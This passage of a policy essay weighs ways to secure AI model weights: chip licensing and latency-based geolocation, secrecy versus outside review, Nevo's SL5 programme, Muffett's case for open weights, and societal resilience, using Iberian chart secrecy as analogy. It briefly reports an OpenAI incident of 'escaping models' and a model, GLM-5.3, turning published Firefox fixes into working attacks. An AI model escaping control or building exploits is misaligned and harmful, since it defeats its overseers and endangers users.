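Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat these chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming each recipient, and owners would have to report resales or moves. The chips could also help to prove where they were. A computer at a known location would send the chip a signal and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most

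200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres

away along the cable. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem more distant, but could not make a distant chip seem much closer. Checks from several places would be enough to tell which country it was in. This only works if the smuggler can't extract the chip's secret key and have another computer answer for it.

Chip controls are much better at slowing a rival company than at stopping misuse by a small group, which needs only enough chips to run a finished model. In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, the security engineer Muffett mentions people running models with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers for fun. Models presumably run slowly on such computers, but an attacker who needs only a few answers can wait.

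Restricting a complement may also lead a rival to find its own supply, as Philip II's port closure of 1594 helped push the Dutch towards Asia. *Sovereign by necessity* points to Galileo, the satellite navigation system that Europe built even though the United States, its longtime ally, already ran GPS. Before restricting anything, a government should ask how soon the other side could do without it.

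### Errors that secrecy hides

Secrecy can also prevent people from finding mistakes, as it did in Spain when restrictions kept Cabot's critic from the official chart and outside scholars from the royal cosmographers' work. Anyone deciding how much secrecy to use should take this into account.

A calculation shows why this conflicts with limiting the number of holders. Suppose each reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a serious flaw and a 1 per cent chance of leaking the secret within a year, all independently.

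| Reviewers | Chance that everyone misses the flaw | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 50 | 0.5 per cent | 39 per cent |

The figures are invented, and real reviewers often miss the same things as each other. But a holder who looks only at the last column will always choose five reviewers and may never learn what those reviewers missed.

AI developers can partly escape this choice. Outside researchers can test a model through an interface without having its weights, whereas a pilot needed the chart itself to test it. They can also study records of what a model did. When METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated OpenAI's July incident, they found that the company had missed several chances to notice the problem (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

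Outsiders find it harder to assess security itself. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal writes that Anthropic objected that RAND had done the reviews without access to its internal systems. The criticism is fair, but only Anthropic could have granted that access. In its August risk report, Anthropic had described nation-state attackers using previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and added that no frontier developer could stop them.

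There are good reasons to limit what outsiders can see. Detailed knowledge of a flaw helps attackers as well as reviewers. GLM-5.3, for example, turned Firefox's published fixes into working attacks. Letting more people see a mistake also does not guarantee that anyone will correct it, as with Seville's rarely revised pattern chart.

### Nevo's sprint to SL5

RAND's Sella Nevo, who helped create the security scale for model weights, wants the US government to spend the next two to three years making the scale's top level achievable. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies will not do this alone, because they would suffer only part of the damage from a theft and a company that spent heavily on security could fall behind competitors that did not.

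The sale of the Cantino chart illustrates the first problem. Whoever sold it received 12 ducats, while any loss of trade fell on the crown. Portugal could bring a chartmaker's interests closer to the crown's by rewarding his loyalty, as it did with Homem, but it did not reward everyone who knew the geography.

Nevo's programme would have government agencies check and harden AI companies' software, pay for research into tamper-resistant chips, and help companies screen staff. The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important systems every three months to test their security, which none of the Casa's known inspections did.

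The programme would also build small secure facilities that could run models but not train them from scratch. These could house a model found to be dangerous after training. Full-scale government-owned sites would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars.

Nevo presents all this as a way to create "optionality", meaning that the country would prepare the tools now and decide later whether to use them. Manuel's order of 1504 supports preparing early, since it came after Cantino had left with his chart. A secure data centre also takes much longer to set up than a royal order takes to issue.

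Hendrycks and colleagues think security against superpowers could take years of extreme focus and deprive the US of much of its foreign talent. It might also alarm rivals. They expect a state that fears a rival will use AI to dominate it to sabotage the rival's projects, and believe moving researchers to an isolated site would make escalation more likely.

Nevo answers that having the option does not in itself slow anyone down. That is true of tools nobody has switched on, though the sites would still be expensive and rivals might notice them. Switching them on would have its own drawbacks. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, who lists isolated networks, tighter supply chains and less staff access among the measures companies need. These measures could also slow the development of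 new models.

Portugal's history cannot show whether SL5 would work, because the crown never tried anything comparable. It could not confine knowledge of the route to India to one building and still send ships along it. The history supports Nevo's view of private incentives much more strongly than it supports his chosen solution.

### Muffett's case for giving models away

Muffett thinks guarding weights is pointless and that the way to compete is to give models away and innovate faster than everyone else. His main evidence is Unix, an operating system owned by AT&T. Universities needed its source code for research, so AT&T gave it to them under strict legal conditions. People largely ignored the conditions, and programmers passed copies around from about 1975. Around 1995 Linux, which anyone could use and change, became a credible replacement, and most commercial versions of Unix then declined.

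Muffett predicted that openness would give China, Japan and India a great opportunity, and he seems to have been right about China. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that China has embraced open-weight models, and that researchers say this is narrowing its gap with the United States.

The Unix story is weaker evidence about theft. Linux's programmers wrote their own code, so better protection of AT&T's code would not have stopped them. Independent work overtook Unix, and it is a serious threat to algorithmic insights too. By Muffett's dates, AT&T also had some twenty years before a credible open replacement appeared, a delay that would be valuable to an AI developer whose lead is only a few months.

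He mentions cryptography as another failure of control but doesn't develop the argument. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption software in the 1990s and largely gave up in 2000, after the methods had spread worldwide. But an encryption program can be short enough to print in a book, so it resembles an algorithmic insight more than it resembles weights that fill terabytes.

Portugal's bans did not stop foreigners from buying charts, which supports Muffett on one point. But Portugal went on profiting for decades after the leak, perhaps partly because of secrecy about its rutters, and this counts against his conclusion. Spain's printed manuals are a mixed example of openness. John Davis improved on the instruments they described, as an advocate of openness might expect, but did so for English sailors.

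Muffett writes about competition and does not discuss models that could help someone kill large numbers of people. A company that regrets giving away a product can release a better one, but it cannot take back the first.

### Preparing for models that spread

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a broad range of defences and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. They accept that slowing change can buy "valuable time", but object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake.

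Some of this work needs no new powers over AI companies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* discusses ways to improve resilience without restricting what developers can release, and why governments have been reluctant to pay for them.

Portugal's experience gives Kapoor and colleagues some support. Warships stopped the Castilians on the Gold Coast after secrecy had failed, and forts and fleets in Asia went on protecting Portuguese trade after the charts had leaked. The comparison is awkward because Portugal attacked competitors to protect an empire, which is a much worse aim than keeping a hospital working after a cyberattack.

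Portugal also lost its trade gradually to successive rival fleets and had years to respond, and no leaked chart could have started an epidemic. The history therefore offers no evidence about whether resilience would be enough against the worst uses of AI, for which a society might have to prepare correctly before the first attack.

Resilience and secrecy can support each other. As a rough approximation,

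expected harm = chance of a leak × harm if it happens.

Halving either number halves the expected harm, and halving both cuts it to a quarter, so a government can begin with whichever is cheaper to reduce. Resilience also reduces harm from models that nobody had to steal. GLM-5.3's developer had already published the model's weights when it attacked Firefox, so faster updates to users' browsers would have helped, but better security at an AI company would not.
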